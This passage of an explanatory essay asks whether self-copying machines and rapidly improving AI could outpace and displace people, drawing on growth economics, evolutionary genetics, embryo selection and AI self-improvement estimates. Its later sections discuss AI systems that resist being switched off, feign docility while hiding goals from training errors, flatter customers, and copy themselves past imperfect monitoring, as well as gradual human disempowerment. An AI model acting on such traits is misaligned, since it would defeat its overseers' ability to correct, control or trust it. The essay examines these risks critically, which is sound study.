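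In the third stage, very small machines build things from the atomic scale up. Nobody can make such machines yet. Davidson and Hadshar think their number could eventually double in days or weeks, mainly because some animal populations do.

### Comparison with living things

| What multiplies | Doubling time | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria in a rich broth | About 20 minutes | Sugar, amino acids and salts, already dissolved |
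| The fastest-growing duckweeds, tiny floating plants | One to two days | Light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Days | Food made by other organisms |
| Rats in good conditions | About 6 weeks | Food made by other organisms |
| People, at the fastest growth on record | 30 years or slightly more | Land, plants and animals |
| NASA's lunar factory, as designed | About 1 year | Lunar soil, sunlight and some parts from Earth |
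| Binder's automated economy, before consumption | 9 to 14 months | Ore, fuel and AI that can do every job |
| Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | One year to a few years | Existing industry and AI that can do every job |
| Davidson and Hadshar's atomic-scale machines | Days or weeks | Technology that does not exist |

A bacterium in broth absorbs finished amino acids and sugar, assembles them at body temperature, and can divide in 20 minutes. If it has to make its own amino acids from sugar and simple salts, it usually takes about an hour or more. A steelworks has no supply of finished materials to absorb, so somebody has to dig the ore, heat it to over 1,500°C and build the power plant that supplies the heat. For the economy to double, the mines, railways and power plants have to double along with the factories.

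Duckweed is a better comparison, because it collects its own energy and builds its tissues from simple materials. It shows that it is physically possible for something running on sunlight to reproduce itself within days. But duckweed is mostly water and cannot smelt metal or carry electricity over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar use rats as their cautious example because rats have brains and fairly strong bodies. But rats eat food that plants or other animals have already made, so their six weeks in good conditions leave out most of the production that a robot economy would have to do for itself.

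Fast doubling doesn't last long in nature either. If bacteria kept dividing every 20 minutes, the descendants of one cell would weigh more than the Earth in about two days. In a flask, bacteria run out of food within hours.

### What would slow the doubling

A power plant has to produce the energy that went into building it before it adds anything. The time this takes is its energy payback time. If all the output of a power system went into building more of the same, its growth rate could not exceed

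g = 1 / (energy payback time).

Large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, so solar power could not double in less than about eight months even if all its output went into building more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with factories running day and night and ignoring construction delays, the economy would grow at 0.79 a year on the present mix of fuels, doubling in 11 months. If it relied on solar power and batteries, it would grow at only 0.45 a year and double in 18 months. Binder thinks this switch would be necessary, because building enough equipment for an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate.

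Metals are less of a problem on his figures. Poorer ores mean copper and nickel mines would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but mining is such a small part of the economy that growth would hardly slow. Aluminium can also replace copper in most cables.

Chips could hold growth back much more than their share of output suggests. An advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion and usually takes years to build and equip. The machines that print the finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, which makes only a few dozen of the most advanced type a year. Three firms make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. An input-output table can miss these limits because it records what an industry buys but not how quickly its suppliers could expand. Binder also treats the American economy as self-sufficient, which makes fast growth look easier, although the United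 States imports most of its advanced chips. Robots could use less advanced chips, which more factories can make, but those chips would probably need more electricity for the same work.

Permits delay construction even when the materials are ready. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects finished in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from the request for a grid connection to the start of operation. In the two-industry economy, a one-year wait before each new machine and robot could start work would lengthen the doubling time from 1 year to 1.6 years, and a five-year wait would lengthen it to 3.5 years. These figures overstate the effect of paperwork, since a company can apply for permits long before it buys equipment. A limit on the number of permits is more serious, because it stops exponential growth altogether.

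Heat sets a limit that no government can change. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, almost all of which ends up as heat. If energy use grew in step with the economy, six or seven doublings would produce enough heat to warm the Earth about as strongly as human greenhouse gases do now. Solar panels mostly avoid this by using sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but after 13 doublings the economy would need about as much power as all the sunlight reaching the planet provides. At one doubling a year, growth on Earth could therefore continue for little more than a decade unless each unit of output needed much less energy.

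### Present growth

Actual growth is much slower than these calculations suggest. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock doubles in eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, but nearly a third of these replaced old ones. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, so it does not expect explosive growth in the next few years.

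Most of these machines are fixed arms that repeat a set task, and they couldn't run a factory on their own. Humanoid robots are much rarer. According to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, the federation counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many bought to produce training data for AI. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million deliveries by 2030.

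Installed AI computing capacity is growing much faster, doubling in under nine months. That growth partly reflects better chip designs and a shift of production towards AI. Total chip factory capacity grows slowly. The industry association SEMI forecast in 2024 that it would rise by 7% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about ten years. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres' electricity use had grown by about 12% a year over the previous five years, a rate that doubles it in about six years. The report projected that this use would more than double between 2024 and 2030.

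These rates can't refute Binder's estimate, because people still staff the factories and his estimate applies only once they no longer have to. But the rates show that AI computing can grow very quickly while the industries that supply it grow slowly. Davidson and Hadshar mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw materials, workers and power from a much larger economy, which is not possible when the whole economy has to double.

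### Possible and likely growth

Commenting on a podcast about Binder's work (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), Grilo (2026) objects that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but has given very little evidence of how likely it is. An input-output table can show what factories could build, but not whether AI will be able to do every job or whether governments and owners would choose to build so much.

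Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but argues that this is a prediction about technology rather than economics.

Binder had already replied to several more specific doubts before Grilo's comment appeared. He argues that slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years but not prevent it. If people still had to do one task in 20, he thinks workers freed from the other 19 could keep up with it until production had grown twentyfold (see "Which work might remain with people"). As for demand, giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present output. That would create demand for three or four doublings of output, but not obviously for a dozen.

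Binder's main reply is that competition would make restraint difficult. Even if most governments banned automated factories, he expects that "someone would say yes", and that country could become far richer and better armed than the others. With the same technology and a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half.

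That reply is convincing for large industrial countries in a military race, but less so for small ones. A country with 1% of the world's industry would need almost seven doublings to match the current output of all the others combined. At one doubling a year, the other countries would have about seven years to change their minds or stop selling it chips and machine tools. The first doubling would probably take longer, because the country would have to start by building the industries that make machines.

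## How fast bodies, brains and AI systems are redesigned

A factory that copies itself makes more machines, but not better ones. The biological argument also needs AI systems to improve faster than people do. How long an improvement takes depends on the time it takes to produce each new version and on the number of versions it needs. If each version takes a time τ and the improvement needs n of them, the total is

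T = n × τ.

The time between versions, τ, is about 27 years for human genes (one generation) and a few months for AI models. How much each version changes matters just as much, since twenty minor updates may achieve less than one thorough redesign.

### Natural selection

A better version of a gene spreads because people without it die younger or have fewer children. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane used this fact to estimate how fast evolution can go. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct his reasoning. Suppose a share p of a population of N has the better version, and everyone else's chance of survival is lower by s. Each generation then has

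s(1 − p)N

deaths that would not have happened if everyone had the better version. Haldane called these selective deaths, and counted children never born among them. Over the whole time the gene takes to spread, they add up to about 2N × ln(1/p₀) in a species with two copies of each gene, where p₀ is the share of copies that are of the better version at the start. If that is one in 10,000, the total is about 18 times the population.

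The strength of selection does not affect this result, because strong selection kills more people in each generation but finishes sooner. Haldane raised the total to 30 times the population to allow for less favourable cases. He then assumed that only about 10% of deaths could be selective, because accidents and most diseases kill people regardless of which version of the gene they have. One gene could therefore replace another only once in 300 generations, or about 8,000 years for people.

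Later geneticists lowered the figure. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every better version at once, and Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970 that such an individual probably doesn't exist. Using the best individual likely to exist in a population of a million, he arrived at about 20 generations. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the ideal individual in another way, by asking how many offspring a population can afford to lose. If each adult leaves k offspring that survive everything except selection, the shortest average interval between replacements is

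ln(1/p₀) / ln k

generations. With Haldane's one in 10,000 and k = 1.1, which matches his 10%, this gives 97 generations.

| Estimate | Generations per gene | Years, at 26.9 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | 8,100 |
| Nei and Felsenstein | 97 | 2,600 |
| Ewens | About 20 | About 540 |

Matheson and colleagues also doubt the 10%. They analysed an experiment with 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. If half of human deaths could be selective, k would be 2 and the interval would fall to 13 generations. But these were garden plants that scatter many seeds, while people have few children, so the human figure is probably much lower.

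In Nunney's simulations (*The cost of natural selection revisited*, 2003), large populations adapted faster than Haldane's limit allows, but small ones adapted more slowly because useful mutations appeared too rarely. Genes that spread at the same time can also slow each other's spread. Weissman and Barton (*Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, 2012) calculated that this allows at most one replacement every 200 generations per centimorgan, a unit of distance along the chromosomes. The human genome is about 3,500 centimorgans long, so this limit would still allow about 17 replacements per generation.

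These limits concern the average interval between replacements. Many genes can spread at once, and each replacement takes far longer than that interval. A version of a gene that improves survival by 1% per copy needs about 1,800 generations, or 50,000 years, to go from one in 10,000 copies of that gene to nearly all of them.

The brain changed even more slowly. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 fossil skulls covering 3.2 million years, or 127,600 generations of 25 years. On his trend line, brain volume rose from about 375 cubic centimetres to about 1,400, doubling every 1.7 million years. Nearly all the growth happened in two periods, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from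 within-species encephalization*, also found faster growth in the more recent lineages.

Evolution can go faster than it did over that record. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-term rate, but most of these changes cancelled out. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so for long periods selection probably favoured brains of the size people already had.

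### Choosing and editing embryos

Deliberate selection doesn't have to wait for anyone to die. In fertility treatment, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and add up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

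15 × m × √(h/2).

Here h is the share of IQ differences between people that the score can predict. Dividing it by two accounts for siblings sharing much of their DNA. The factor m is how far, in standard deviations, the best of several embryos is above the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred, so collecting ten times as many embryos less than doubles the gain.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points, but this requires a genetic score that predicts half of the differences in IQ between people, and no such score exists. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, found that the common genetic variants it considered could account for about a third of the differences, which limits the gain to 9 points. With the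 scores available in 2019, Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of only about 2.5 points. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was advertising a gain of more than six.

Nobody has raised enough children from selected embryos to check any of these figures. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), a review of embryo testing, describes selection on many-gene scores as experimental and says most of the evidence comes from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer risk, notes that scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. This is a serious weakness because embryos from the same parents are siblings.

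Even if the gain were 11.5 points, a second round of embryo selection would have to wait until the first children were old enough to have children. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, which is less than two generations, and larger effects later.

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells might speed up the redesign of humans. A laboratory could create embryos, select the best, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and repeat this several times without anyone being born. Scientists have bred mice from such cells, but nobody has yet had a child this way. The method would shorten every round except the last, since somebody would still have to raise the final child.

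Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the child will pass the change on. Unlike selection, it isn't limited to the variants the parents have, and an editor could make many changes in one round. *Embryo editing* makes this case using a 2015 study in which the variant with the largest effect was associated with about half an IQ point per copy. At that rate, ten points would take about twenty successful edits. It would probably take many more, because most variants have smaller effects and a variant associated with higher IQ doesn't necessarily cause it.

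Germline editing has hardly begun. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials. In 2025, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, and a start-up called Preventive announced $30 million in funding to study whether the method could be made safe. Researchers would need to follow the children for decades to find out whether an edit had done harm, so a careful programme would be about as slow as breeding.

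### How fast AI models improve

Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and further training of an existing model takes much less time. Companies therefore release new versions often. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 5 in late July 2026, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September. At three months per version, developers could produce more than a hundred versions in one human generation.

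Researchers measure how much each version adds by estimating algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If efficiency triples, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that differ widely. Some cover only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, while others also include everything that comes after it.

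| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Time for the necessary compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 21 months |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 9 months |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 8 months |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 7 months |
| 10-fold | All stages | Under 4 months |

After five years, the lowest rate would make training about 8 times more efficient and the highest 100,000 times. Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Researchers usually can't observe efficiency directly, so they credit better algorithms with any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Recent estimates are especially doubtful because few companies have revealed how much compute they have used for models since 2024. The difference between small and large models also suggests that some new methods help only when compute grows too, so algorithms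 might improve more slowly if the supply of chips stopped growing.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks ability instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the horizon was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success.

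These figures have become harder to interpret as models improve. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. By May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers longer estimates unreliable with its present tasks. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs, and few jobs consist of well-defined tasks that a computer can score. The time horizon is good evidence that models have improved quickly at programming, but not that they have improved equally quickly at running a business or repairing a boiler.

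### When improvement feeds on itself

So far people have directed these improvements, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane correctly noted in 2025 that nobody had observed the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. Good thought it would follow "unquestionably" once machines were better than people at designing machines. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so an explosion also requires each improvement to reduce the effort needed for the next one by more than the added difficulty increases it.

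Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of all the research done so far yields r doublings of efficiency. Each further doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, from a workforce twice as large, so it takes

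2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Value of r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times |

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, ten doublings take a little over three years instead of five. If r is 0.4, the fourth doubling alone takes more than eleven years. The estimated range for r therefore includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that progress would accelerate through software alone. It thinks acceleration is more likely if AI also designs better chips, and more likely still if robots build them, but new chip factories take years to build (How fast machines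 could build more machines).

The speed of AI progress doesn't show whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, and finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A feedback loop can also become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

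Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with data from AI companies and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the researchers assume that the next tripling of efficiency will need three times the effort. Tripling efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. The loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if 7 more points make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

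In a survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, to Claude Opus 4.8. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

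The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold under the same formula is about 7%, and the fourfold gain would be enough. If it has grown only 1.5-fold, the threshold is over 40%. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that the gain per point is rising, so a 9% average since early 2025 may understate the current figure. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

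Their paper suggests also estimating the gain from what companies spend on AI workers. By its figures, a point on the index would add 15% to research only if at least half of all research spending went on running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That is about $150,000 over a working year, probably much less than the company spends on each researcher's salary and experiments. If spending kept growing at that pace, it could reach the required half within a year or two, and this objection would no longer apply.

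Anthropic has published more direct measures of what AI contributes. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a change from people writing all the code to agents writing and editing whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's code, compared with less than 5% before Anthropic released its coding tool, and the amount of code per person has risen eightfold. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, especially when it is so easy to produce. A better test compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

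In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Both findings can be true because AI may speed up only part of the work. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher's total output rises only 1.6-fold. Experiments also still have to run. According to an estimate by You (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the final training of models used only 10%.

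AI may also speed up one part of training and leave another unchanged. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute. If AI made one of them need almost no compute, the total would fall by only about half, however good the AI became at that process. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in their growth simulations (Which work might remain with people). For now, models do best where a computer can check the answer. They beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Progress might therefore accelerate in mathematics and programming well before it does in work where results are slow or hard to judge.

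### Improvement through culture and tools

The average human brain reached about 1,500 millilitres in the late Old Stone Age and has shrunk slightly since, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Almost everything that makes a modern engineer more capable than a hunter of 30,000 years ago comes from language, schooling, writing and machines. On this view, comparing AI with genetic change makes people seem far more fixed than they are.

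The objection is right about the past. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a rise known as the Flynn effect. That is about eight points in a generation, without any change in DNA, and more than three times what Karavani and colleagues expected from one round of embryo selection. But El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite studies that found stagnation or decline in several rich countries.

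Culture still improves much more slowly than AI has recently. American output per person, a rough measure of what people can do with their tools and knowledge, has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling about every 35 years. Culture is slower partly because people, unlike copies of a model, each have to learn an improvement separately.

But AI is also a tool, and its users become more capable as it improves. A doctor with a better diagnostic program may treat patients better without learning any more medicine. This weakens the biological argument as long as the person still contributes something. Chess suggests this period may be short. In 2005, amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, and for some years people working with programs could beat programs alone. Today's programs are so strong that human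 advice rarely helps them. People play better chess than before because they train with the programs, but they have not caught up.

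## Whether faster copying would displace people

Faster copying would displace people only if the machines, or whoever directs them, also took something people need. Otherwise, machines could multiply and improve much faster than people while people stayed as numerous and as rich as before. Similarly, people kept playing chess after programs became better at it.

### What a difference in growth rates proves

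Suppose there is one machine for every million people. If the number of machines doubles every year and the human population stays constant, there will be as many machines as people after log₂(1,000,000) years, or about 20.

| Year | Machines per million people | People's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 20 | About 1 million | 49% |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 0.09% |

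After ten years, machines still make up only a thousandth of the total, so the change would be easy to overlook. Starting with a thousand times fewer machines would delay equality by only ten years. The doubling time matters more. At the eight years of today's industrial robots, equality would take 160 years. If the human population is growing too, the time is

t = ln(P/M) / (g_M − g_P),

where P and M are the starting numbers of people and machines, and g_P and g_M are their continuous growth rates. Human growth of 1% a year would delay equality by less than four months.

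As long as the number of machines grows faster than the number of people, people's share of the total approaches zero. The difference in growth rates alone doesn't show that people would be displaced. In the table, people go from nearly all of the total to less than a thousandth of it, while their number stays the same. Mobile phone subscriptions already outnumber people and haven't displaced anyone.

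### When one population drives out another

Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra competition equations to work out whether two populations that need the same resources can both survive. For H people and M machines, the equations are

dH/dt = r_H H [1 − (H + aM)/K_H]

dM/dt = r_M M [1 − (M + bH)/K_M].

K_H is the number of people the available resources could support if there were no machines, and K_M is the number of machines they could support if there were no people. The rates r_H and r_M are how fast each population grows when resources are plentiful. The number a is the fraction of one person's resources that one machine uses, and b is the number of machines that could run on what one person uses.

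Machines drive people to extinction if both of these conditions hold:

- aK_M > K_H, which means that a full population of machines uses up everything people could live on;
- K_M > bK_H, which means that a full population of people still leaves enough for machines to multiply.

Neither condition includes a growth rate, so faster growth usually brings the same outcome sooner. It can change the outcome only when a full population of either kind would shut out the other, because the result then depends on which gets ahead first.

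Suppose the earth could support 10 billion people or 100 billion machines, and that b is 1. The long-run result then depends on how much each machine takes from people.

| Fraction of a person's resources that one machine uses (a) | People in the long run | Machines in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 90 billion |
| 0.05 | 5.3 billion | 94.7 billion |
| 0.2 | None | 100 billion |

Land use gives a rough idea of when machines might start to compete with people. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person. A solar farm produces around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so a machine that draws a kilowatt needs about 100 square metres. Sixty such machines would need as much land as feeds one person. If machines doubled every year from one per million people, there would be sixty per person after about 26 years. They could use deserts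 first, but the whole Sahara would power only about 11 machines per person, a number they would reach in year 24. Spare land would therefore delay a conflict by only a few years if the doubling continued.

The equations also assume that every machine leaves people with less, but a tractor helps farmers feed more people. The human population also doesn't simply grow until it runs out of resources. Birth rates are lowest in rich countries, so a falling population would not by itself be evidence that machines were displacing people. The biological argument works only if machines or their owners have a reason to use more and more resources for something other than people. Owners might outbid everyone else for land and energy (What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it), and some argue that evolution will produce machines that take resources for themselves.

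### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this argument. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
- Retention: new versions resemble earlier ones, because developers modify or imitate what already exists.
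- Differential fitness: some versions spread more widely than others.

AI systems probably meet all three conditions, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out. The danger depends on which traits help an AI system spread.

Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be bad for people, even if nobody wants a dangerous machine. A company is less likely to switch off an AI system that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily do without. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. Companies that let AI make decisions unchecked will move faster than companies that review every decision.

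Hendrycks calls the resulting systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He applies the term even to many cases in which an AI system takes over someone's job, so a perfectly obedient machine could count as selfish. Evidence that selfish systems in this sense are spreading would therefore not show that machines were about to seize land or power.

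The speed of selection depends on how quickly generations pass. If a version of an AI system makes 5% more copies per generation than its rivals, it takes about 140 generations to grow from one in a thousand systems to half of them. At three months per generation, roughly how long it now takes to train a leading model, that is 35 years. Hendrycks imagines systems that rewrite themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and even at one generation an hour, the same growth would take six days. His argument is therefore much more worrying if AI systems control their own redesign than if companies continue to release new versions a few times a year.

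The Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used.

### A market with machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) builds such a model. In its economy, firms buy machines and electricity, and each machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it starts producing goods for people. In the best case for people, each machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and everything else it produces is for human use. Ely and Szentes ask whether the market would stop the spread of a machine that, because of a copying error, makes slightly more than one copy.

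If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop machines that make too many copies from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for such machines, so a firm that owns one can't sell the copies. The firm would lose money running the machine at full power, so it cuts the machine's electricity. The machine then makes at most one copy, which keeps its kind from spreading.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, a faulty machine gets as much electricity as any other, and its descendants multiply. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

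The surprising result concerns the case between these two. Ely and Szentes let buyers observe how many copies a machine makes, but with a small random error. However small the error, the only stable outcome is still the one with no human consumption. If a machine makes h copies, where h is slightly above 1, and G is the probability that its reading still looks normal, its numbers grow by at least

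h × G

per generation. A tiny increase in h raises the number of copies directly but hardly changes the risk of detection.

For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 copies, with small errors more likely than large ones, and buyers scrap all the copies from any machine with a reading above 1.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies has a 12.5% chance of such a reading. The number of these machines changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92, so they die out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has only a 0.5% chance of such a reading, so the number of these machines grows by a factor of 1.005.

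But such machines need about 140 generations to double. If buyers measure ten times more accurately, the fastest-spreading faulty machines need about 14,000 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that imperfect monitoring eventually fails, but good monitoring could delay the failure for a very long time. They also assume that people can't modify the software. In practice, owners who noticed their machines making fewer and fewer goods could replace the program.

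### Breeders and their competitors

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks on similar grounds. They point out that Lewontin's three conditions also apply to dogs, which people have bred for obedience for thousands of years. An aggressive dog is likely to leave fewer descendants because its owner won't breed from it. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and discard.

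Owners also controlled the breeding of working horses (Why working horses disappeared), which made the horses useful rather than dangerous. But Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral.

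An AI system might pretend to be docile so that people keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. That answers the objection to their claim about natural selection, but deception could still be dangerous, because a system could acquire a bad goal through a mistake in training and then hide it.

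Hendrycks's best answer to the comparison with dogs is that breeders compete too. Suppose one company selects AI systems for honesty and another for telling customers what they want to hear. If customers prefer flattery, the second company grows and its systems spread, even though people chose every one of them. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results nobody intended but deny that a ruthless market must favour selfish machines. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy.

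Flying has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, partly because everyone hears about crashes and regulators can ground an aircraft. A flattering or subtly dishonest AI system may never cause anything as visible as a crash, and governments in an arms race have no regulator above them. Human control over copying is therefore a stronger protection in consumer markets than in war.

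### Humans and AI as a joint unit

Two populations sometimes combine instead of one driving out the other. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, were free-living bacteria until they joined with another microbe and the two began to reproduce as one. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI could also become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination.

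For this to happen, the combinations would have to differ, reproduce and pass on their traits. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with red and green bacteria that were identical except for their colour and the green ones' faster growth. Researchers grew mixtures of them in 60 small wells and every two days replaced half of the mixtures with samples from the other half. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both colours survived. Selection on pairs can therefore protect the slower-growing partner, but here it did so only because the researchers kept choosing in its favour.

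Rainey suggests that a society could do something similar by giving every child an AI device with software copied from the parents' devices. But selection on families would be only as fast as human generations, which take about 27 years each. Today, millions of unrelated people use the same few models, so children inherit hardly any differences in AI from their parents.

AI could let companies reproduce much faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy it to a new site and hire people to work with it. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves best, and those companies would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's instructions. Rainey warns that people could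 end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

Dependence alone wouldn't create such a unit. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* notes that people now rely on one another more than ever, but that this doesn't make societies reproduce as organisms do. Rainey's comparison is also an incomplete guide to AGI, because cells still need mitochondria, whereas a company whose machines could do every job might not need employees.

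### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any hostile machine or sudden leap in ability. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal say, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can keep running while people lose the means to make them serve human interests. Losing influence in one area can then weaken it in another, as when companies that no longer need workers lobby against the taxes that support the unemployed.

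Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI could have different effects from earlier automation because it can do mental work, spread worldwide, matter to national security, and serve almost any purpose, whereas a tractor could replace farm workers but not the police.

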